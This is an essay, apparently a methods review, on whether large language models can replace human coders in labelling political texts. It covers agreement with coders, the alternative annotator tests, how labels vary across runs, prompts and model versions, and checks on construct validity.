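Suppose a candidate posts, "The mayor promised 200 new nurses and hired 60." The codebook defines any criticism of an opponent as negative. A model labels the post negative, but the human coder labeled it "not negative", so this counts as a model error. The model or the coder may have misapplied the codebook. Or the codebook may be unclear about whether stating a fact that embarrasses an opponent is criticism, in which case a careful reader could defend either label. Accuracy, F1 and alpha against a single coder treat all three cases alike.

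With only one label per text, researchers cannot tell these cases apart. Teams that discuss their disagreements and save only the agreed label have the same problem, because they lose the record of which texts they disagreed on. Separate labels from several coders keep that record. If four other coders all call the nurses post negative, the reference label was probably a mistake. If they split two against two, the post is hard to classify or the codebook is vague, and the model's disagreement with any one coder is weak evidence against it.

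### Fourteen studies, three coders, thirteen models

Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean designed *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* around this problem. They took 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added a fourteenth, on whether governments present climate change as a security threat, because that concept probably appears rarely in models' training data. From each article they chose one concept and drew 100 texts at random. The three, all PhD students, labelled every text yes or no, without training and without discussing hard cases. Thirteen models labelled the same texts from the same codebooks. The oldest was Mistral 7B, a small open model from May 2024, and the newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

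The table shows how well the three coders agreed. Its last column gives the number of texts on which they split, calculated from the published agreement rates. This calculation is exact because three coders choosing between two labels must either all agree or split two to one.

| Concept | Texts | Alpha among the three coders | Texts out of 100 that split them (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
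| Negative campaigning | Messages from an election experiment | 0.869 | 2 |
| Taxes as a cost of climate action | Survey answers | 0.745 | 10 |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.734 | 18 |
| Finance | Summaries of European Parliament votes | 0.639 | 21 |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.460 | 23 |
| Climate security | United Nations speeches | 0.431 | 19 |
| Gun control | Gun-lobby editorials, letters to newspapers | 0.411 | 42 |
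| Western dysfunction | Descriptions of state-media videos | 0.392 | 17 |
| Fund allocation | Indian village assemblies | 0.382 | 22 |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with diplomats | 0.372 | 15 |
| Art of rulership | Medieval advice to rulers | 0.363 | 37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | Cold War policy memos | 0.266 | 54 |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.224 | 45 |
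| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.022 | 70 |

Only negative campaigning has an alpha above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80, and only two more concepts are above 0.67. Some of the low alphas are partly due to rare positives, which is why commercial issues has a lower alpha than fiscal policy even though coders disagreed on fewer of its texts.

The top and bottom rows are the most useful to anyone studying campaigns. The negative campaigning texts were messages of at most 140 characters that participants wrote while playing candidates in a laboratory election. Much as Geer does, the codebook counted any criticism of the opponent's behaviour, quality or performance as negative. Coders rarely had to guess, but the published figures imply that only about five of the 100 messages contained an attack, so disagreement on two more messages would have lowered alpha to about 0.74.

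For emotive rhetoric, coders had to decide whether a speaker used emotionally charged words to evoke feelings. The codebook listed "strong language without clear emotional appeal or intent" as a borderline case but gave no rule for deciding it. The coders disagreed on 70 speeches, and would have disagreed on about 68 if they had assigned the same labels at random. Coding fear appeals requires a similar guess about the wording's intended effect on an audience, so agreement under a short codebook for fear would probably be closer to the level for emotive rhetoric than to the level for negative campaigning.

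### Do models and people stumble on the same texts?

On the seven concepts where human coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an average alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28 and those models between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. That is true of the best models, but a model at 0.47 falls clearly short of the coders' 0.61. Each average covers only seven studies, though, and is quite uncertain.

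They then examined which texts the disagreements occurred on. In a leave-one-human-out test, they set aside one of the three coders and called a text clear if the other two agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not. They compared each model with the coder they had set aside, and repeated this for all three coders. On the concepts with higher agreement, the models matched that coder on about 89 per cent of clear texts and 66 per cent of ambiguous ones. On the other concepts, the figures were 81 and 65 per cent.

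With only two labels, the coder set aside on an ambiguous text must agree with one of the other two, and so always belongs to the majority. The 66 per cent is therefore roughly how often the models matched a two-to-one majority. Random guessing would match it 50 per cent of the time, so the higher figure suggests that the majority label on an ambiguous text still carries some information and that the models capture part of it.

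The models also disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the human coders. The measure of disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. On the higher-agreement concepts, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split, which is close to the 0.26 that two dissenting models out of 13 would give.

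Experts disagreed more on the texts where the models disagreed. For two of the studies, five political scientists who work on the subject labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the first ten and 60 per cent on the second. The 165 American crowd-workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study, showed the same pattern, but they agreed with the three coders much less than the models did.

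Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and the coding rules. The overlap alone does not establish this, because a hard text can still have one right answer. In Törnberg's test of party recognition, for example, the experts disagreed about the tweet on Down Syndrome Awareness Month, but its author was a Republican.

Rewriting a codebook gives better evidence. One of the three wrote longer instructions for the Cold War memos, where the task is to tell whether a text is mainly about an adversary's domestic politics and resolve or about its armed forces. The new codebook had more explicit rules for including and excluding texts, guidance for mixed cases and worked examples of both kinds. The people and the models then relabelled the same 100 memos. Alpha among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to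 0.64 with the people. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before, perhaps because they could not follow longer instructions.

Some of the people's improvement may come from having seen the memos before. That cannot explain the models' improvement, because they keep no memory between runs, and the longer codebook also helped the crowd-workers. Agreement can also rise while validity falls, but that does not seem to have happened here, because the new labels matched the original study's annotations about as often as the three coders matched one another.

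### When the human benchmark is weak

The coders had no training, no pilot round and no chance to reconcile their readings, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The comparison is therefore with careful people who had only a written codebook. Most of the original studies had not published their codebooks, so the three researchers rebuilt them from the articles, using about ten words for each definition. GPT-5.5 wrote the first drafts, which the researchers checked and corrected. GPT-5.5 was also one of the 13 models tested, and instructions drafted by a model may suit models better than people. The sample of 100 texts per study is small, especially for the rarer concepts.

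They answered some of these worries by repeating the exercise on three other datasets with detailed codebooks written by the original researchers or later specialists. In one, six coders sorted sentences from British manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, and their average alpha was only 0.45. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached an alpha of about 0.44 with these coders. In another, on nostalgia in manifestos, the original coders' alpha was 0.56, and GPT-5.5's alpha with them was 0.54. Low human agreement is therefore not just a result of thin codebooks or untrained students, and the best models still agree with human coders about as well as the coders agree with one another.

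Whether it is good enough for a model to match the agreement between two human coders depends on what the model would replace. Suppose half the texts are positive, and each coder labels any text correctly with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. Two such coders agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of texts, which is an alpha of about 0.36, typical of the lower half of the table. A model with the same error rate, and errors also independent of the coders', would agree with each coder equally often, and one in five of its labels would be wrong. A majority vote of three such coders would be wrong on about one text in ten. Matching the agreement between two people is therefore a reason to use the model in place of one coder, but a poor reason to replace a team that takes a majority vote.

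A model more accurate than the coders would agree with each of them more than they agree with one another. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, it would match each coder on 77 per cent of texts, an alpha of 0.54. This may be why some models beat the human average on the harder concepts. But the same pattern would appear if a model had absorbed the mistakes that people tend to share, and agreement figures cannot distinguish the two explanations. For emotive rhetoric, where the coders agreed no better than chance, matching them is not evidence of accuracy, because random labels would match them just as well.

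### A statistical test for replacing a coder

When a study describes a model's agreement with human coders as "comparable" to the coders' agreement with each other, readers must decide for themselves whether it is close enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test that gives a yes-or-no result. It compares the model with each coder in turn, using the remaining coders as the standard.

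1. At least three people label the same random sample, typically 50 to 100 texts, and the model labels it too.
2. The researcher sets one coder aside, say coder C. For each text, C's score is the share of the remaining coders who gave the same label as C. The model gets a score in the same way.
3. The researcher calculates the share of texts on which the model's score is at least as high as C's, written ρ(model), and the share on which C's score is at least as high as the model's, written ρ(C). A tie counts towards both.
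4. A paired t-test checks whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(C) − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every coder and adjusts the results for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

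Suppose three skilled coders label 100 posts, and the model and coder C are each scored against the other two coders. The model scores higher on 6 posts, C scores higher on 12, and they tie on 82, so ρ(model) is 0.88 and ρ(C) is 0.94. The model is worse by 0.06, but this is significantly less than the 0.15 allowed for skilled coders (p is about 0.02), so the model wins the comparison. With the crowd-worker allowance of 0.1, it would lose. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its lower cost, under an allowance that the researcher chooses. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to justify that choice.

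If A and B disagree about a post, any yes-or-no label matches exactly one of them, so C and the model tie. Only posts on which the other two coders agree can therefore count for or against the model.

The test works poorly for rare concepts. Suppose 4 of 100 posts are fear appeals and all three coders find all four. A program that always answers "no" does as well as each coder on 96 posts and worse on 4. Its deficit of 0.04 is significantly below even the strictest of the three allowances, so the program passes. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced categories, and anyone testing a model on fear appeals or rare attacks would need it.

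They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. The dataset closest to political text was a set of climate news articles, for which four skilled annotators had answered yes-or-no questions about framing. GPT-4o won against all four. Results were more mixed where experts had rated the emotional support that chatbots gave queer teenagers, and the models tended to fail on the aspects that required emotional understanding or a sense of context.

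Calderon and colleagues also warn that a researcher could recruit poor coders on purpose so that a model passes. They recommend publishing the coders' agreement and, where it is low, using more texts and an allowance below 0.1.

A successor to the test makes the weak-benchmark problem easier to see. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human labels for each text, replace one with the model's, and compare alpha before and after. The model passes if, allowing for sampling error,

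α(mixed) > α(human) − 0.1 × (1 − α(human))

which lets disagreement grow by at most a tenth. Because alpha corrects for chance, a program that always answered "no" in the fear example would fail, as alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.49. But the allowance widens as human agreement drops. If the coders' alpha is 0.05, the allowance is 0.095. Two of the three pairs in a panel include the replaced coder, so random labels would cost only about two-thirds of 0.05, or 0.03, and would pass. In simulations, random labels passed only when human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. That would rule out emotive rhetoric in the table above and barely admit smoking bans.

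One dataset in their trials, images of everyday objects and animals, had known answers, and the test did well on it. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. These results are worse than those from the 14 political science studies. Part of the gap comes from the models, since 11 of the 18 were small open ones, and the most successful, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The rest depends on the task. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion where human alpha was 0.31, although the work of Nakamura and colleagues suggests that models should do as well as people at that level of agreement. Social scientists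 therefore cannot assume that models will do well on a new concept.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the model and all the coders make together, because both take the coders as the standard.

### Who sets the standard?

Researchers used to assume that human coding was the right standard, since people plainly read better than dictionary methods and simple classifiers. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of how political scientists use language models, argues that human-coded gold standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks, so construct validity and robustness matter more.

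James Bisbee and Arthur Spirling have partly given up the human standard. In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art* (2025), they still insist on a gold-standard sample for estimating how often a cheaper model mislabels texts, but they would let a leading model produce it instead of people. They titled a 2026 working paper *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 missed 34 per cent of the social media posts that human coders had labelled offensive and flagged 15 per cent of the others. Researchers can use error rates like these to correct a regression that relies on the model's labels. The correction pulls the result towards any mistakes in the standard, whether human coders or a leading model supplied it. If a leading model supplied it, the cheaper model being tested will also look more accurate than it is when the two share mistakes.

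ContentBench, a public benchmark for coding tasks, takes its first set of reference labels from models. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write social media posts about academic research in five categories, such as praise, critique and sarcasm. A post received a reference label only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on it, and Haman then checked every label by hand. The best low-cost models matched these 1,000 labels about 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that runs on a researcher's own computer, matched the labels for only 4 per cent of the hardest sarcastic posts.

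These labels are stable and cheap, and the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. But two of the three judges also wrote the posts, and requiring unanimity removes the posts on which models disagree. In the 14 political science studies, people also disagreed on the texts that divided models. The 97 to 99 per cent therefore applies to easy cases, as Haman acknowledges, and is little evidence of how the same models would do on a corpus that includes the nurses post. Haman leaves open the possibility that later parts of the benchmark will use human-coded labels.

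Any scheme that lets models set the standard is open to the objection that the researcher decides what the concept means, and this holds even if people are no better at reading the texts. Thirteen models might all apply "negative" only to unfair criticism, as many citizens do, and their labels would be wrong for a study that counts any criticism. Pangakis and Wolken take a similar position in practice. Their "human-centered" framework requires researchers to validate a model against human labels on each new task.

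The researcher's authority over the definition does not make every human label correct. Hired coders have no more authority over it than a model does, and researchers can also misread posts. When the definition doesn't settle how to label a text, the researcher can decide and add the decision to the codebook for both people and models to follow.

Nakamura and colleagues propose a workflow in which the researcher labels a small random sample by hand, revises the codebook, and drops any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. The researcher then reads the texts on which the remaining models disagree and revises the codebook again until clearer rules stop helping. If some texts stay undecided, the researcher calculates the final estimate with all of them coded one way and then the other, which gives a range.

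Reading the texts on which models disagree is an efficient way to find gaps in a codebook. It will not uncover a misreading that all the models share, such as taking "negative" to mean "unfair", because the models agree on those texts. Only the random sample can reveal that kind of error, so it needs to be large enough to contain a fair number of positives.

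## Reliability: repeated runs, reworded prompts and changed models

Suppose that in January a researcher uses a commercial model to label 10,000 campaign posts for negativity. In June a journal reviewer asks for a rerun, and 600 posts get a different label. The model may give varying answers to identical requests, the researcher may have reworded the prompt, or the company may have replaced the model with a newer one under the same name. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the researcher can separate them by rerunning the labelling with nothing changed, then with only the wording changed, then with only the model changed.

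Researchers use different terms for these kinds of reliability. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call a result replicable if the same data, code and model produce it again, robust if it holds with a different but reasonable model or prompt, and reproducible if the same model produces a similar result on new data. Some disciplines swap the meanings of "replicable" and "reproducible", and Krippendorff uses "replicability" for agreement between independent coders. A claim that labels are "reproducible" is therefore unclear unless its author states what stayed the same.

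### The same prompt, run again

A generative model gives every candidate for the next token a score, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the score of candidate k, the sum runs over all candidates, and T is the temperature, which the researcher can usually set. The software then draws one candidate at random with these probabilities. Suppose that for the post about the mayor's nurses, "negative" has a score of 2.0, "not negative" has 1.9, and all other candidates score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the model labels the post negative in about 52 per cent of runs. At 0.1 it does so in 73 per cent, so two runs still disagree nearly four times in ten. At 0 the software skips the draw and takes the candidate with the highest score.

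Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary between runs. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, attribute this to large models running on many processors in parallel with rounded numbers. Adding rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. This is harmless for most posts, but it can swap two labels whose scores are almost equal. If a model writes out its reasoning before the label, one changed word early on can also alter everything after it.

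How much labels vary between identical requests at temperature 0 depends on the model and the task. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classify Americans' survey answers about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral. Labels still varied at temperature 0, and the amount of variation differed between models and prompts. Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis*, cite a study by González-Bustamante in which most models repeated their labels almost perfectly at temperature 0, while GPT-4's consistency fell short of an acceptable level. They advise researchers to test for this variation and report it. Two or three runs on a few hundred texts are enough to expose a serious problem.

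Runs have to be compared text by text, because two runs with the same accuracy can still disagree. If each mislabels 100 of 1,000 posts and they have no errors in common, both are 90% accurate but they disagree on 200 posts.

A model can repeat its labels perfectly and still be wrong every time, for example by treating every mention of an opponent as an attack. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Google's Gemma 4 three times on a political advertising task and got F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, so all three runs were about equally far from the human labels.

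Temperature 0 also hides which texts are borderline. A post that the model would label negative 52 per cent of the time looks the same as one it would label negative 99.9 per cent of the time. A researcher looking for borderline texts learns more from several runs at a higher temperature, or from the label probabilities where the software provides them.

### The same instruction in other words

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts for each of two tasks, ten formal and ten conversational. Within each task, the prompts had the same meaning, labels and formatting. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, labelled the same texts with every prompt at temperature 0. One task, from the TREC dataset, is to sort 500 questions by whether the answer is a number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. The other uses 1,200 statements rated by PolitiFact's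 fact-checkers, 200 from each of six ratings from "true" to "pants on fire".

Liu measures inter-prompt reliability with a pairwise agreement rate. For prompts i and j and N texts,

PARᵢⱼ = (texts that get the same label with both prompts) / N

Twenty prompts make 190 pairs. The mean of the 190 agreement rates measures how consistent the labels are when the prompt is reworded, and their standard deviation measures how much this varies between pairs. For ranked labels such as the truth ratings, Liu also uses a version with partial credit, which averages 1 − |sᵢ − sⱼ| / D over the texts, where s is a label's position on the scale and D is the largest possible distance. Neither version uses the reference labels, so Liu reports accuracy separately. For the truth ratings, accuracy is closeness to PolitiFact's rating, again with partial credit.

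| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question types: accuracy with the worst and best prompt | 0.546 and 0.808 | 0.392 and 0.756 |
| Question types: mean accuracy | 0.718 | 0.578 |
| Truth ratings: closeness with the worst and best prompt | 0.755 and 0.770 | 0.692 and 0.721 |
| Truth ratings: mean closeness | 0.763 | 0.709 |

On the question task, GPT-4o-mini's mean agreement rate was 0.71, so two prompts with the same meaning produced different labels for 29 per cent of the questions on average. The best prompt asked the model to "identify the type of answer the question is expecting", while the worst asked what kind of answer a person who poses the question is expecting. Few researchers would see a reason to prefer one, but the model labelled 131 more of the 500 questions correctly with the best prompt than with the worst.

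The truth ratings look far steadier, and Liu concludes that labels resist rewording when a task draws on factual knowledge. Liu calls the pattern "stubborn consistency" because the models were often wrong and stayed wrong in similar ways. The figures support this conclusion less well than they seem to. Partial credit narrows the range of scores. If the six ratings are evenly spaced, answering "half true" to every statement earns 0.70 on this sample, close to Llama's average of 0.709. When Liu counted only identical labels, agreement between prompts ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. Even the most consistent pair of prompts agreed only about as often as the average pair did for GPT-4o-mini on the question task. The low standard deviation (0.05 to 0.06) means only that disagreement was similar for every pair, not that it was rare.

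The example prompts for the two tasks also differ, in that the fact-checking prompts define every rating while the question prompts list the six labels without explaining them. The definitions may have made the labels more consistent, and Liu's design cannot separate their effect from that of factual knowledge.

One person wrote all the prompts, so the study may understate how much wording varies among researchers. The agreement rate is also not corrected for chance, so it can look high for a rare category such as fear appeals even when Krippendorff's alpha is low.

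Liu's remedy is to label each text with several prompts and keep the most common label. For GPT-4o-mini on the question task, two votes of ten prompts each agreed on about 95 per cent of the questions. This figure probably overstates the reliability of voting, because two sets of ten prompts drawn at random from the same 20 share five on average. Voting also multiplies the cost by the number of prompts, and it cannot correct a mistake that most of the prompts produce.

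### Scoring stability with alpha

Törnberg's *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) already recommends rerunning a prompt, paraphrasing it and comparing the labels with alpha. Barrie and colleagues turned this advice into software that runs the researcher's prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts and treats each run as a coder. A separate paraphrasing model then rewrites the prompt ten times at each of 25 temperature settings, and each version also counts as a coder. Low settings produce close rewordings of the kind a researcher might write. At high settings the paraphrases drift in meaning or become garbled, so a fall in alpha is less worrying. The instruction about the answer format stays the same throughout, and an alpha of 0.8 serves as a rough benchmark.

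The test covered 12 tasks from six datasets, using GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1. On most tasks, the model gave similar labels on every run. Its labels were less consistent when the prompt was reworded. Even with mild paraphrases, alpha fell below 0.8 or varied widely on seven of the 12 tasks, including detecting stances in political tweets and judging the tone of news articles.

A low reliability score can have different causes. When Barrie and colleagues had a model sort survey answers by the most important issue, alpha rose sharply once they excluded replies in the wrong format, so the main problem was formatting rather than the model's grasp of the categories. In another task, the model guessed a person's vote from a short profile that left out party and ideology. Excluding malformed replies barely raised alpha there, presumably because the profiles contained too little information.

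The GPT-3.5 tests cost about $158 in total, and samples as small as 2 per cent of the texts recovered the main patterns for most datasets. GPT-3.5 is long outdated, so the individual scores are a poor guide to current models. The procedure is still useful because it needs no human labels, though their absence limits what it can show. Barrie and colleagues present it as a check to run before validation.

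### Changing what the prompt contains

Changing a prompt's definitions, examples or answer format changes the content of the instruction as well as its wording. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested ChatGPT, PaLM 2 and Falcon 7B on toxicity, sentiment, stance towards rumours and the framing of news. They varied the prompt's length, whether it included a definition, whether it asked for a label or a number, and whether it asked for an explanation. Asking for numerical scores made all three models less accurate and less likely to answer in the required form. Otherwise, the best combination depended on the task. Small changes to the prompt could also greatly shift the share of texts in each category.

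Results from Gunes and colleagues show how large such a shift can be. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of bills in the US Congress by policy topic. When the prompt described each topic, the model put almost twice as many bills under macroeconomics as the human coders did, judging by the published precision and recall. When the prompt had a few notes on tricky cases instead, the model put less than a third as many there. A researcher tracking Congress's attention to the economy would get very different results from the two prompts.

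The number of texts per request can also affect the labels. Gunes and colleagues found that, in more than half of their prompt set-ups, at least one larger batch size was more accurate than sending bills one at a time. But Kravets-Meinke and colleagues recommend sending one text at a time, because a text's label can depend on its position in the batch. That is the safer default for a researcher who cannot test both.

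### Six models on four tasks

Most of these studies used commercial models. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, instead compared six open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT OSS, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1. They ran all six on the same hardware with the same weight compression, and varied one choice at a time. They compared the models using zero-shot prompts.

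| Task | Texts | Source of the human labels | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of a proposal, from 1 to 5 | 1,110 contributions to debates among EU finance ministers | One coder, with a quarter of the texts coded twice | Llama 3.1 |
| How near or distant climate impacts seem, in three steps | 1,037 sentences from European Parliament speeches | Majority of three coders | Qwen 3 |
| Economic news, positive or negative | 420 newspaper extracts | Average of at least seven crowd-workers | DeepSeek R1 |
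| Policy topic, eight categories | 4,165 speeches in New Zealand's parliament | One coder, checked against three others on 250 speeches | GPT OSS |

A different model came first on each task. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT OSS and Qwen 3 did best and Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 did worst, with a gap of more than 0.15 in F1 between the best and worst models. GPT OSS was the smallest of the six models.

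Model size was also a poor guide to performance within model families. Gemma 3 improved with size, then levelled off. Qwen 3's performance rose and fell from one size to the next. DeepSeek R1 did best with 8 billion parameters (the weights a model learns) and dropped sharply after that. This was because DeepSeek built the 8-billion and 70-billion versions on Llama and the sizes in between on Qwen 2.5, according to the technical documentation.

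Labelled examples helped some models and hurt others. DeepSeek R1 gained about 0.05 on average and rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on the climate task. GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two strongest models without examples, lost about 0.04 and 0.03 when given them. Gemma 3 hardly changed.

Two popular prompting techniques had equally erratic effects. A persona is an opening line such as "You are an expert political scientist", and chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. On the climate task, Llama 3.1's score fell from 0.57 to 0.23 with a persona and rose to 0.64 with chain of thought. On economic news, DeepSeek R1's score fell from 0.71 to 0.47 with chain of thought. Across all the models, the average effect of each technique was close to zero.

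McLaren and colleagues ran each condition once, at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The climate scores need particular caution because only about 112 of the 1,037 sentences mention environmental impacts, and only about 45 of those reach the third step, where the label is "near" or "distant". A gain of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily vanish on a rerun, but a fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is much harder to explain as noise. The conclusion that no setting is best everywhere does not depend on the small differences.

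### Choosing a set-up and scoring it fairly

With so many models and prompts to choose from, a researcher has to try several combinations, and each one tried adds to the risk of picking one that merely suits the test texts. If six models each label 80 per cent of texts correctly, with independent errors, the best score among them on a sample of 200 texts will average almost 84 per cent through luck alone. Real models share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but trying dozens of prompts as well increases it again.

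McLaren and colleagues recommend first freezing the codebook's definitions, categories and examples, so that people and models work from the same instructions. The researcher then runs two or three affordable model families zero-shot on a human-coded sample, typically a few hundred texts spread over the categories. If the best model's results are not good enough, the researcher adds few-shot examples, drawn from a separate set of texts, and tries personas or chain of thought only if the results are still poor. Once every choice is final, the researcher scores the set-up on another human-coded sample that played no part in those choices, and reports that score.

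They allow a researcher who gives the model the coders' own codebook, unmodified, to skip the extra sample. This removes the temptation to tune the prompt, but choosing the best of several models on one sample still overstates that model's performance, so the extra sample is worth having whenever more than one model is being considered.

Choosing the model before trying examples could rule out one that improves a lot with them, as DeepSeek R1 did on the climate task. The risk was small in their data, since DeepSeek R1 reached only 0.68 with examples, while Qwen 3 scored above 0.7 without any. Where labelling is cheap, it is safer to test every shortlisted model with and without examples.

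### When the model behind the name changes

A carefully chosen set-up can become unavailable when a company changes or retires the model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that OpenAI updates the models behind names ending in "latest" without notice. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues add that companies retire old models without archiving them, and cite a study in which apparently the same model gave different results only weeks apart.

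Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling measured the drift by repeating the same labelling tasks over several months, according to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's summary. The language models' labels varied more between rounds than those of crowd-workers, except for the labels of a Llama model run on the researchers' own machine, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that several pools might also have differed from one another. This is a fair objection to the comparison with people, but it does not affect the difference between the local model and the others.

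Good records help to detect a change. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) sets a good example by logging the exact version that the provider returned on every call and, for two models run locally, the code that identifies the exact state of the downloaded files. The DeepSeek R1 case shows why a family name is too vague even for open models. McLaren and colleagues also want papers to state the full prompt, the temperature and related settings, the compression of the weights and the hardware. But Fang and colleagues point out that recording the version does not restore access to a model that the company has withdrawn.

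Archived open weights solve that problem because another researcher can load the same file years later. Small differences between runs may remain, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose judging a replication by whether its results fall within a preset margin, such as two standard deviations of the original scores. For the three Gemma 4 runs, that margin would be about 0.002 in F1.

The drawback of an archive is that its models age. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, were the oldest models in the comparison by McLaren and colleagues and the weakest on average. In the 14 political science studies, the oldest model tested also agreed least with the coders. But older models are not always worse, since Llama 3.1 came first on the approval task, and six models are too few to separate the effect of age from that of their other differences. Gunes and colleagues suggest that newer models may bring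 little improvement, but their argument concerns conventional numerical data, and they admit that text may be different. It makes sense to test an archived model and a current one on the same human-coded sample. If the current model is clearly more accurate, using the older one for repeatability means accepting more errors.

Agreement between the old and new models would be only limited evidence that their labels are correct, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared five prompted set-ups on tweets that human coders had sorted into civil and uncivil. On average across pairs of set-ups, both were wrong on 52 per cent of the tweets that at least one got wrong. Independent errors would have given 13 per cent. Two of the five set-ups used the same model, which raises the 52 per cent figure somewhat, and some of the "errors" may be the human coders' mistakes.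 All five were wrong on 298 tweets, a tenth of the total. RoBERTa, an encoder model finetuned on the human labels, was right on 182 of those, perhaps partly because it had learned the coders' habits. Replacing one prompted model with another is therefore a weaker test than replacing it with a different kind of model.

Researchers who need a commercial model can publish the labels, the exact prompt and the human-coded test sample. Others can then rerun the analysis after the model is withdrawn and check whether its successor labels the same texts better.

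## Validity: whether the labels capture the concept

A model can agree closely with human coders, repeat its labels on every run, and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose coders mark 20 of 200 test posts as fear appeals, and 18 of those 20 are about crime. A model that marks every post about crime, 22 in all, gets an F1 score of 0.86. If the parties' fear appeals at the next election are about hospitals instead, the same model will miss nearly all of them. The test score didn't reveal this problem because the crime posts and the fear appeals in the test sample were largely the same posts.

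Agreement with human labels is therefore only one kind of evidence for validity, or what Desai and colleagues call construct validity. They distinguish six kinds and illustrate them with a measure of how safe people feel in their neighbourhood. The table adapts their questions to fear appeals in campaign posts.

| Kind of validity | Question | A check for a fear-appeal measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
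| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | Read 100 random labels and ask whether the overall share of fear appeals is believable |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept? | Score it separately on threats to health, safety, income and the nation |
| Convergent | Does it agree with another measure of the same concept? | Compare it with trained coders on a random sample, using a chance-corrected coefficient |
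| Discriminant | Does it pick up a neighbouring concept instead? | Run it on angry or critical posts that contain no threat |
| Predictive | Does it relate to outcomes outside the labels? | Ask whether readers feel more afraid after the posts it marked |
| Hypothesis | Does it behave as theory leads one to expect? | Ask whether posts about crime contain more fear appeals than posts about arts funding |

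A bad measure can pass some of these checks. The model that marks every post about crime would look fine to anyone reading a sample of its labels, since 18 of its 22 positives are right. It would also pass the hypothesis check, because it marks all the posts about crime and none about the arts. But it would fail the content check, because it marks no threats to health.

A researcher testing whether opposition parties frighten voters more than governing parties do can't also use that pattern as evidence of the measure's hypothesis validity. Predictive evidence needs care too, because a clumsy fear appeal may frighten nobody and still count as one under a codebook that judges wording.

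### Separating fear from anger and negativity

Discriminant validity matters most for fear appeals, because so many of them are also attacks. A small set of contrasting texts is a good first test of whether a model separates the two. "They closed the maternity ward and voted themselves a pay rise. Shameful!" is angry and negative but doesn't warn the reader of any threat. If a model marks it as a fear appeal, the model is probably responding to hostility. A model that misses a leaflet about smoking and lung cancer may be relying on criticism of an opponent to identify fear appeals.

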